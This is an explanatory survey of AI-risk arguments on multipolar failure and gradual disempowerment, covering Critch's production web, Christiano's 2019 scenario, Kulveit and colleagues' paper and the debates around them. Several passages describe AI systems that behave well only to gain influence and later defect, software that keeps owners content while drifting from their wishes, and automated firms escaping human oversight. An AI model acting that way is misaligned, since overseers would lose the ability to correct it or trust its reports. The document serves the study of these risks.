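# Misaligned corporations and economies as an AI risk: multipolar failure and gradual disempowerment

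## The comparison between corporations and misaligned AI

Multipolar failure and gradual disempowerment are closely related accounts of how people could lose control of the world to AI without any single system seizing it. In both, firms and governments hand more and more of their work to AI in pursuit of a narrow measure of success, such as profit or output, until human wishes have little effect on what the economy produces. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) tells the story of multipolar failure, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from the economy to culture and the state. Both cite earlier writing about companies that run without people. That writing builds on a comparison that has circulated since at least 2013, between corporations and AI systems with the wrong goals.

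The comparison depends on defining alignment broadly, as the degree to which an AI model, a firm or a whole economy does what the people it exists to serve want. Kulveit and colleagues use the word in this sense and add that the term does not imply that a system is just or unjust. A bank that sells its customers products they do not understand is badly aligned with them, though perhaps well aligned with its shareholders.

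### The corporations objection

Most writing on catastrophic AI risk concerns power-seeking AI: AI systems that try to gain control over people or resources for goals of their own. The standard argument starts from the expectation that companies will build AI systems more capable than any person, and that many of these systems will pursue goals, because such systems are useful. Nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the goals that people have, so its goals will probably differ from theirs. Control over money, machines and people helps with almost any goal, so the system has a reason to acquire it, and may succeed because it is more capable than its makers.

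Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, tested this argument by changing its subject. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.) Where the original premises speak of AI systems, she wrote "corporations":

1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, since goal-directed behavior pays.
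2. Its goals, if it pursues them without limit, will be disastrous for people. Nobody has a procedure for giving a corporation human values, and a simple goal such as maximizing revenue may work well for a time, until the corporation has enough influence to pursue it in ways that blatantly harm society.
3. Corporations with such goals could take control of the future, because each of them far exceeds an individual in capability and can gather power and resources more easily than people can.

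Grace applies the revenue example to corporations unchanged from her outline of the AI case, where it describes a machine that serves its company well at first but later becomes dangerous. She concedes that a couple of premises about machine-learning training do not apply to corporations, but she thinks the argument works without them.

This form of the argument for AI risk may prove too much, because it implies that corporations should by now be on course to destroy or rule humanity. Grace grants that the argument identifies real problems with corporations, but observes that hardly anyone considers those problems an existential threat. Corporations seek power and their goals only partly overlap with human goals, but people and other organizations have more or less kept them in check.

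Grace objects that the argument is missing a premise. Defenders might say that people inside a corporation can rein it in, or that corporations are not clever enough or not coherent enough to take over. She answers that the argument then has to mention these restraints and explain why they would not hold for AI. Her objection leaves open whether AI is safe, and she concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she could not see how anyone would find it overwhelmingly likely.

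### The usual reply and its gap

The usual reply is that corporations consist of people, so they are limited to the speed and quality of human thought. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* makes this argument briefly, using terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A corporation comes close to collective superintelligence because it can split a large task, such as designing every part of a smartphone, into thousands of pieces that individual people can handle. But no number of programmers will write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

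Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, develops the reply further in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, software with the full range of human mental abilities). He built a toy model of a team that collects one idea from each member and keeps the best. Idea quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Miles reports that the best idea averages about 125 with a hundred people and about 135 with a thousand. An exact calculation gives higher figures, roughly 150 and 165, but also shows diminishing gains. The expected best of *n* ideas grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of *n*, so each tenfold increase in staff raises it by less than the one before.

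Even this overestimates what a corporation can do, as Miles says, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognize the best one. His example is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. A commentator thought the move was a mistake, and a committee of human players would have rejected it, but it more or less won the game.

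Corporations are also limited in how quickly they can react. Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time it takes to respond to a single event. A corporation can have superhuman throughput, but it cannot react faster than its slowest necessary component, which is a person. Governments can regulate companies partly because companies are slow to react.

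This answers Grace's demand, because human speed and human judgment restrain corporations but might not restrain advanced software. However, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a short reply to Grace, points out that the most powerful organizations are states, which have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them many times. Companies might keep such weapons too, if states let them. Some of the safety that Grace observed may therefore come from governments strong enough to restrain corporations.

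Miles also assumed, for simplicity, that corporations use no AI. The limits he describes are all limits of human staff. Once software makes a firm's decisions, the speed of its staff no longer limits how fast it reacts, and the judgment of its managers no longer limits how good its plans are. His account explains why corporations staffed by people have stayed under control, but the explanation weakens as firms replace those people with software. The economist Glen Weyl has a similar concern, though he is more sympathetic to the comparison. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), he counts corporations, democracies and religions as existing superintelligences, and warns that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lose the feedback that keeps them stable.

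### The comparison as a warning

Other writers accept the comparison and find it alarming. In 2013, Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* raised the possibility that the pursuit of profit had long been closely aligned with human benefit, though never identical to it, and that the two had begun to diverge.

*Feeding the Beast* (Leggett, 2021) proposes a mechanism for this idea. Leggett argues that a computer is anything that turns inputs into outputs by rules, whatever it is made of. By this definition, a market is a computer that takes in supply and demand and puts out an allocation of goods, and a capital market puts out the allocation of investment that yields the highest return. Limited liability lets investors pool money while risking only what they put in, so most of them care only about the return. Company law then requires managers to put shareholder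 value first, and employees who press for other priorities risk their jobs. The firms with the highest returns attract more capital and grow. This competition would favor ruthless firms even if the law didn't require managers to put shareholders first.

Leggett concludes that the corporate market is almost certainly an existential threat, because it values human welfare only where welfare is necessary for a return. But firms need workers who are fit to work and customers with money to spend, and as long as they do, the search for returns supports a good deal of human welfare as a by-product. Leggett's mechanism is therefore compatible with the fairly benign history that Grace describes, but it would be much more worrying if firms could earn their returns without people.

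The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander begins his Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* (2016) with an imagined but ordinary company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology as a force for good, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but it also serves human purposes at every stage.

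Now the company replaces its inventor with an algorithm that searches for better battery designs, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software that runs the business. Each change raises profits. The company still serves human purposes, because people buy the cars and own the shares. Then a venture capital fund run by an algorithm takes over the shares, and the company switches to making batteries for trucks that haul raw materials between other firms. Its work no longer has any connection to what people want. In the last step, this happens across the whole economy. Automated banks lend to automated companies, which make goods for other automated companies. Mines, railways and factories multiply, and measured growth is high. Alexander called this an ascended economy.

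In the smallest version, one company buys steel and sells mining robots, and a second buys the robots and sells steel. The two could keep each other in business forever without an outside customer.

Alexander doubted his own story. The first companies must have sold to people, and later ones sold to those companies, so every chain of orders ought to end with a human customer and every chain of ownership with a human shareholder. Nobody gains by financing a closed loop. One could still form by accident, or the economy could drift away from serving people. If a hundred layers of firms separate a mine from the final consumer, and each layer serves the next slightly wrongly, the mine may end up serving nobody. He gives a real example of an accident, in which two pricing algorithms reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics cost more than $20 million. A loop between two programs is weak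 evidence that a whole economy could fall into one, and Alexander says he does not know enough to judge. He also expected superintelligence to emerge suddenly from a laboratory before such an economy had time to grow.

He was more confident in his argument about regulation. Companies already look for loopholes in government rules, and usually find some. If highly capable software ran the companies, the political problem of regulating corporations would turn into the technical problem of aligning AI, which he considered much worse.

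Human ownership is the main safeguard in Alexander's account. Grace also relies on it when she argues that AI systems will find it hard to accumulate power if their earnings go to human owners. Ownership protects people only while the owners understand what their property is doing and can direct it. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano gave reasons to think owners would lose this ability.

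Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A campaign can learn by trial and error what makes Bob vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it helps more with measurable goals, such as reducing reported crimes or increasing wealth on paper, than with reducing actual crime or increasing control over resources.

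Institutions already pursue proxies for their real goals. Profit, for example, is a rough measure of what a company does for its customers, and the two mostly move together while companies have limited ways to raise profit. Christiano expects that, with powerful AI searching for more ways to do so, more and more profit will come from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. He also expects police forces to reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors, he predicts, will still "own" shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers will manipulate them into believing that they have had an effect on the world.

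For a while, people will notice these failures and fix the measures. Later, the fixes become too complicated for people to work out, so they rely on more trial and error by machines, which again aims at something measurable. A state that slows this process falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Christiano supports none of this with data. He also concedes that the early stages would resemble familiar corporate lobbying, with people really getting richer, which makes the scenario hard to distinguish from ordinary institutional failure while it is happening. Much depends on whether AI can help people audit institutions as fast as it helps institutions game their measures.

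The second half of his post returns to power-seeking AI. Training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well only because it helps them gain more influence. These systems might then stop behaving well when a crisis gives them the chance.

### Obedient AI and competing owners

Christiano says both halves of his account follow if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators want. Success would bring single-single alignment, in which one AI system reliably does what its one user or owner wants. A firm could then rely on its software, but its relations with competitors would be unchanged. Those relations matter most in a multipolar scenario, a future with many powerful AI-using actors, none of them dominant.

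Such actors can run into a bargaining failure, an outcome that all parties dislike but none can escape on its own, because they reach no binding agreement. Suppose a town's two bakeries both open on Sundays. Each baker would rather have the day off, and the town would buy as much bread in six days as in seven. But a baker who closes alone loses customers to the other, so both keep working. Even if perfectly obedient robots did the baking, neither baker could close on Sundays without losing customers. Stefan Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that successfully aligning each AI system does not sufficiently address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure between them, and that developers cannot safely leave the systems to solve this problem themselves.

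Critch's post and Kulveit and colleagues' paper bear on Grace's objection because both are about what happens when AI replaces the humans inside firms. Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with each other and need no human input. Kulveit and colleagues argued that institutions serve people largely because they still need people to function. Neither Critch nor Kulveit and colleagues presented their work as a reply to Grace. Critch published his post on 31 March 2021, seventeen months before hers, and Kulveit and colleagues contrasted their scenario with abrupt AI takeover.

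## 2021 to 2024: Critch's production web and the dispute over aligned firms

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes how AI could lead to human extinction without any one person, company or machine causing it. He uses the term RAAP for a process that continues in the same direction no matter which agents carry out its steps.

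His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agnostic about who does what, because the group still arrives when different people lead at different moments. Critch added that it may be easier to keep one walker away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by persuading that person alone. He suspected that the same holds for AI, where aligning or shutting down a single system or company may not stop a dangerous process, and may even be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them operate.

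### The production web

The first version of Critch's story, 1a, begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage their staff without them. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes including chief executives.

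The most automated firms close deals fastest and begin to trade mainly with each other. Companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities link up with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, and together they can operate without outside input. Critch calls this the production web and acknowledges that it resembles Alexander's ascended economy. One member firm develops an assistant for engineers that also improves the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

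At this stage people have little to complain about, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The low prices also make it hard to bring a legal case, since antitrust policy is based mainly on harm to consumers. Once the firms switch from human-run banks to digital currencies, which leave no paper trail a person could audit, regulators lose track of them. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them.

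Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can stop the companies. They no longer have to appease anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits people. They gradually use up or destroy resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

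In Critch's version 1b, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In 1c, some banks automate themselves and keep the firms as customers, while regulators demand detailed reports on spending. Countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, but governments find no way to do it without civil war.

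Version 1d takes months instead of years. A company releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency, and developers use it to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are programs that negotiate deals and take a share of the profits. Dozens of DAOs are running by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. They give away houses and food, which keeps the public happy and governments slow to react. In the second year, three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

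All four versions end the same way because each involves competitive pressure to produce. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. A firm that keeps slower human staff loses business to one that does not. The outcome is the same whether managers or engineers are replaced first, and whether banks automate themselves or lose their customers to automated rivals. Anyone who recognises this loop can predict the trend towards replacing people without knowing the order of events.

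The prediction depends on how strong the loop is. One later reviewer, who had every researcher they mentored study the post, still thought it assumed too efficient an economy. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against firms that automate. Such friction would certainly delay the predicted outcome, but would prevent it only if it protected slow firms from faster rivals indefinitely.

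Critch distinguishes agent-focused remedies, which give every AI system and company strong preferences against sidelining or killing people, from agent-agnostic remedies, which reduce competitive pressure and introduce more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary, though he admits that someone still has to work out how much competition is tolerable in any given industry. He also thinks some RAAPs could protect people, and he supports a proposal for private regulators to compete at keeping up with AI.

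### Would an aligned firm behave this way?

The post drew a long debate in its comments. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thought that Critch had described ordinary misalignment, because the management assistants and the DAOs do not do what their owners want. She accepted that AI systems aligned with different owners could still interact in ways that leave all the owners worse off, but argued that the owners could ask those systems to design more cooperative successors.

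Paul Christiano, whose 2019 scenario also ends with shareholders who control nothing, examined the story in more detail. He asked why a firm would maximize production if its shareholders wanted something else. An aligned firm, he argued, would also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce about as efficiently as possible, but it would spend the proceeds as its owners wished. If disaster were approaching, an aligned automated chief executive would explain the situation to the board to get human help in avoiding it. If oxygen ran short, aligned machines would work as hard to secure it as the machines in Critch's story work to secure electricity.

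Christiano also asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine had it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, quoted this question in *How exactly does the terminal goal of benefiting shareholders disappear* and doubted that firms have such a goal today. Firms try to raise the value of their shares, which can hurt their shareholders. A company may raise its share price by poisoning the place where a shareholder lives, or by trapping customers, some of whom own its shares. An investor with stakes in two competitors can lose money when one destroys the other.

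Software that perfectly served a firm's official aim could therefore harm the firm's owners. This possibility is a gap in Christiano's argument, but a limited one, because it does not explain why owners with obedient software would keep that aim once it threatened their lives.

Critch's explanation was competition between boards. He suggested that the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the members want. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them. The software may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. This is a bargaining failure, a term Critch said he should have used more often in the post.

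He also considered alignment a matter of degree, and thought it dangerous to treat a nearly aligned system as fully aligned. If a firm makes a million decisions and each preserves 99.99% of its fidelity to human wishes, the fraction left at the end is 0.9999 to the millionth power, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Rounding 0.9999 up to 1 would suggest that nothing is lost. This calculation assumes that the errors compound and nobody corrects them. Regular check-ins would correct them, so the calculation supports Critch only if boards really do give up the check-ins.

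Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he did not think Critch's software chief executive was close to aligned. He saw a central example of misalignment in software that keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting ever further from what the owner wants. Another commenter suspected that the two men were imagining check-ins that took different amounts of effort. In the commenter's view, the software is only slightly misaligned if a small team can complete a check-in in a couple of days, and competition then causes most of the damage. Needing a large part of the original training effort for each check-in would mean that the software was badly misaligned from the start.

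Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the story depends on both an alignment failure and a coordination failure, and would no longer be very plausible if either were much less severe. Critch agreed. His story therefore gives a reason why competing owners might settle for less alignment than they could have, but it does not show that perfectly aligned firms would destroy humanity. Critch expected companies to work hard on making AI obey them anyway, so he thought an additional researcher would do more good by working on cooperation between companies and countries that use AI. Christiano thought alignment was still the easiest place to make progress. Tom Davidson later raised a related objection to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

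### The cost of looking after people

Critch's argument also requires that firms which neglect people grow faster than firms which look after them. Christiano thought the difference would be tiny. He estimated that if owners on average save and reinvest 99% of their income, an owner who saves only 95% would see their share of the world's wealth fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. Taxes already transfer far more from people who save a lot to people who save little, and wars redistribute even more.

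Christiano gave no working for his estimate. A simple model, which is not his, produces a milder loss. If everyone earns the same return, wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate. While the average owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000, the wealth of the owner who saves 95% grows by 10,000^(0.95/0.99). That owner's share is therefore multiplied by

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

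So the owner keeps more than two thirds of the original share. By the same formula, an owner who saves 90% keeps 43% of the original share, and one who saves 50% keeps about 1%. Human needs are a serious handicap if they take a large part of income throughout the period of growth, but a slight one if they take a few percent.

Supporting people is unlikely to take a large part of an owner's income for long, because people do not need 10,000 times as much food when the economy is 10,000 times larger. If it takes half of an owner's income at first and the cost then stays fixed, in the model that owner keeps about half of the original share, even against rivals who reinvest everything, and nearly all of the loss comes early. This fits Critch's reply to Christiano, in which he agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run and said the danger lay in the early years of competition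 between powerful AI-using actors.

But Critch's boards give up their check-ins to gain speed, which the savings example doesn't account for. A firm that waits for human approval may earn a lower return on everything it owns. By the same formula, a firm whose wealth grows 10% more slowly than its rivals' keeps about 40% of its share after 10,000-fold growth. The low cost of meeting human needs is a good answer to the worry about consumption, but it doesn't settle how much of their returns firms would lose by keeping human oversight.

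When asked why ruthless actors would win, Critch imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture within one of them puts efficiency first. That culture pulls ahead, and the other culture copies the subculture to keep up. Each change is too small to make the leaders negotiate. Critch added that the most production-minded parts of both cultures would cooperate well with each other, because raising output is easier to agree on than protecting human values.

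Christiano asked for a concrete case. American manufacturers that gave their trade secrets to Chinese competitors would lose money, so competition would select against them. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But firms with aligned software could make the same deal, so this example does not show that indifference to people makes cooperation easier.

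### Great powers and honest advisers

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI, doubited that governments would let any of this happen. He pointed out that economic power is concentrated, with the United States, its NATO allies and Japan accounting for over $40 trillion of a world economy of more than $130 trillion, and China for over $14 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. He argued that if AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe, they would warn leaders that everyone, including the leaders, was going to die. A handful of governments could then agree to slow down, and could absorb the losses while staying ahead of smaller rivals.

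Shulman's argument applies to the automated banks and lax jurisdictions of version 1c, because great powers can coerce both. He said it would fail if AI let small firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could block them. He also conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably would not.

Another commenter tested the argument with a war scenario from Critch's post, in which two countries promise automatic and total retaliation and a false alarm sets it off. In the commenter's version, loyal but incompetent military AI persuades each government that such threats are the best strategy. Shulman answered that an AI powerful enough to be given that much authority should be able to forecast the danger. The commenter thought leaders might overrate a system's judgment in war because it had done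 well elsewhere. Reliable warnings therefore require advisers that are honest and also understand how the competition between their governments will end.

In reply to Shulman, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that, during this century, two or more cultures would race to the bottom, each giving up control over its technology until humanity died out. He gave at most about a 3% chance to a unipolar takeover, in which a single power or system seizes control of the world. He said both figures had fallen over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss the risks and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

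### The 2023 version and Critch's rising odds

Two years later Critch retold the story in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), written with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. *TASRA* sorts large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. The production web illustrates the first type, diffusion of responsibility, in which no single group is mainly responsible for the technology. *TASRA* gives the flash crash of 2010 as a real-world example. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage afterwards.

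In the new version, firms pursue a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status instead of simply maximizing production. Their software learned these goals by imitating human business leaders. The ending is also less certain. People may manage to shut the web down, but doing so causes decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. Otherwise they fight the automated companies, or die out before they can organize a defense.

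Critch and Russell also explain more clearly how the production web becomes self-sufficient. Automated firms prefer to deal with other automated firms because those respond faster, so human-run firms lose partners as well as customers. Once the web can supply itself, it has no reason to protect people as either producers or consumers. Christiano's objection still applies to this version, because the boards can no longer tell what their own companies are pursuing.

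Critch and Russell propose regulation as a remedy. They compare algorithms with food, in which small amounts of lead can do slow damage that no individual consumer notices. The US Food and Drug Administration tests and classifies products to prevent such harm, but in 2023 the US had no comparable regulator for algorithms.

Critch's forecasts had become much more pessimistic. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he put the chance of extinction from multipolar effects at about 50%, even if each AI system obeyed its creators and users. He put the chance of extinction from a single out-of-control AI at 15–25%, up from 10–15%. He attributed that increase to the recent behavior of Microsoft, which he had criticized for deploying AI recklessly, but he didn't explain why his multipolar estimate had risen.

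The figures in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) were higher overall. Critch gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first systems with general human-level abilities and die out as a result. He gave another 50% chance that people would survive that period but gradually cede control of the Earth to AI, and die out through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. In the LessWrong comments on the post, he confirmed that the two risks do not overlap, so they total 85%.

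Critch's 2024 post does not mention his 2021 odds or explain why they rose. The multipolar estimates are technically consistent, since "at least 10%" sets no upper limit, but the tone is very different. The estimates for a single system are harder to reconcile. In 2021 Critch put the chance of a unipolar takeover at no more than about 3%, and in 2024 he put the chance of losing control of one early system at 35%.

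His reason for expecting gradual extinction differed from the one he gave in 2021. He now blamed what he called successionism, the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity. He expected between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate an economy without humans, and to gain power as that economy grew. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not a survey, he estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt all right about causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals.

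Successionism lets Critch answer Christiano and Kosoy more directly. A firm can be perfectly aligned with an owner who does not care whether humanity survives, and better alignment would only help that owner. Unlike the trapped boards in Critch's 2021 scenario, which wanted to stop but could not, successionists do not want to stop. However, this argument requires a small minority to prevail over everyone else. One commenter on the LessWrong copy pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the harder task may be getting them to agree that it is coming and what to do about it.

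Critch plans to strengthen industries such as healthcare, farming and education, which serve people rather than machines, so that they have the money and motive to lobby for human interests. He co-founded a healthcare company for this purpose. Another commenter asked how such industries could keep their political influence without economic or military power. Critch answered that they could not, and that humans must keep some economic or political power over machines to survive.

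## 2025: the gradual disempowerment paper and the dispute over who keeps power

While Critch had asked how competition would affect automated firms, Kulveit and colleagues asked in January 2025 why firms and governments have served people as well as they have. That July they published a shorter version at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

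Their argument has six claims that build on each other. Large social systems such as economies and states mostly give people what they want, but this is not guaranteed. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and unintentionally, because the systems need human work and thought to run. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. AI will also be better than people at exploiting a system's existing rewards for harmful behavior. Failures then spread from one system to another, as when a company uses its wealth to get a law changed and the new law makes it wealthier. If several systems drift away from human wishes together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources, affect events, and perhaps even feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment.

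The paper's central idea is implicit alignment, the pull towards human interests that exists because firms and states need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. People exert this influence without meaning to, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but even the worst needed people to carry out their orders, and they eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic human needs. A government that ran on AI might not face these limits.

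One early commenter thought this was nothing new, because corporations and bureaucracies had been taking power away from people for a long time. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's co-authors, agreed that this was a good point. He answered that with AI, these organizations no longer have to keep some people happy and healthy enough to run them. That need had never firmly limited how much they could disempower everyone else, he said, but it gave the people inside them some bargaining power. The commenter replied that laws, whistleblowers and human directors also restrain companies, and that an AI system that broke through those restraints would look much more like an ordinary loss of control.

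### From wages to disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues begin their account of the economy by noting that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and that the labor share, the part of national income paid to people for work, has stayed near 60% for over a century. People therefore do most of the work and also decide, by what they buy, most of what the economy produces. For example, farmers, shippers and baristas work for pay to supply a coffee, and the customer buys it with wages from his or her own job.

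Earlier machines did not change this arrangement. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide which sum to do. Software that also makes that decision could replace the person. If that happened across the economy, most people would lose their main source of income, and firms would then have less reason to make what those people want.

Spending also depends on wages a little less than this account suggests, because consumers spend more than the whole country earns from work. On these two figures, at least a seventh of their spending must already come from other sources, such as profits, rents and borrowing. What happens after wages disappear depends on who receives the rest of the national income.

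The paper gives four reasons why firms would replace people even if nobody wanted the overall result:

- **Competition.** As in Critch's production web, a company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that does not.
- **Scale.** A human expert needs years of training, while a program costs only computing power to copy and can work around the clock.
- **Regulation.** Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but almost nothing comparable for software.
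- **Expectation.** Students avoid occupations that they expect AI to take over, and firms stop training people for them. The shortage of skilled people then makes AI more necessary.

Expectation is the most unusual of these reasons because it can reduce human skills before AI can do the work, and even if the forecasts are wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but stay well off, perhaps living on dividends or government payments. The economy may grow quickly, but almost all of the growth goes into AI operations, such as vast computing centers running calculations that no human understands or has any use for. Humanity can no longer direct most of its resources towards anything it values.

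In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as total output rises. A person whose income doubles while the price of food triples can buy a third less food. Firms might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, because serving machines pays better. Some things, including entertainment and mood-altering drugs, could still be very cheap. The paper compares people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend for food and housing on a system they neither understand nor influence.

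### States that no longer need taxpayers

Governments have historically needed their citizens to pay taxes, staff government offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need drove much of the growth of public education and political rights. Even a dictator depends on the loyalty of soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

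The closest existing comparison is rentier states, whose governments get most of their revenue from sources such as oil. Their rulers do not have to tax most of the population, so citizens take less part in politics, and the rulers can use the money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would be similarly free to ignore its citizens.

Oil money does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one, so much may depend on how strong a country's institutions are when the money arrives. But the comparison may also understate the danger, because oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, and a state that automated those jobs too would have very little to fear from its population.

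The paper makes a similar argument about culture, which it defines broadly to include beliefs, customs and media. Harmful ideas used to limit their own spread, because communities that adopted them tended to decline. Ideas that AI systems write, spread and consume would not have this limit. An early example in the paper is Sydney, the volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Accounts of Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users found they could easily bring out the same behavior in models from other companies.

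### Why redistribution might not be enough

If people lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxes of this kind, but they warn that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes. If the government stopped listening to them, they could not pressure it by withholding work or taxes, and it could cut off their payments to pressure them.

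"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the economy, culture and the state can't be relied on to keep each other in check, because their influence on each other can do harm as easily as good. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. Letting the state regulate AI-made culture would similarly give it more control over what citizens believe about the state.

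The paper proposes four groups of remedies. One is measurement, such as tracking the share of GDP that AI produces and the share of major corporate decisions it makes. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short post, points out that such figures often fail to separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, programmers who have AI write all their code may have lost control of their work, or may simply be getting more done. The post suggests also interviewing people who use the technology.

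Another group of measures would limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect these rules to be mostly stopgaps. Every rule that reduces profit creates a reason to evade it, and countries that adopt strict rules may fall behind countries that do not.

They would also strengthen human influence directly, with faster democratic procedures, better forecasting and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They are unsure how far this would help, since even a direct democracy might serve its citizens badly if AI had already distorted the culture in which they form their opinions. In a later post, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Kulveit imagined that everyone had a perfectly loyal personal AI. He thought this would help somewhat, but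 that individuals could still lose ground because the AI systems of a corporation or a state can coordinate more easily than those of millions of people with different goals. He concluded that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens, although according to the paper, AI will make states less responsive to citizens.

The last proposal, to study how to align a whole society of people and AI systems, is more a research topic than a remedy. The authors admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

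### Who would own the machines?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, published the most detailed criticism of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes he described as very rough. He accepted that people will stop earning wages, but argued that if AI systems are not paid, all income will go to the people who own capital. Those people could have AI invest their money, so they would not fall behind for lack of skill.

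Davidson also argued that AI systems could save little even if they earned wages. Because they are cheap to copy, competition between them would push their pay down towards the cost of the computers they run on, and governments could take more than half of any surplus in tax. He saw no reason why competition would make owners give their AI systems property, since an owner can let a system run unsupervised and still keep the profits. This is an important gap in the paper's account of absolute disempowerment, because AI systems cannot outbid people for land unless somebody gives them money.

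Most people own little capital, so Davidson expected wealth and political power to become concentrated in a few hands. Roger Myerson, a Nobel laureate in economics, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that AI will replace the middle-class staff who process information for companies and governments, which would allow fewer people to direct larger organizations.

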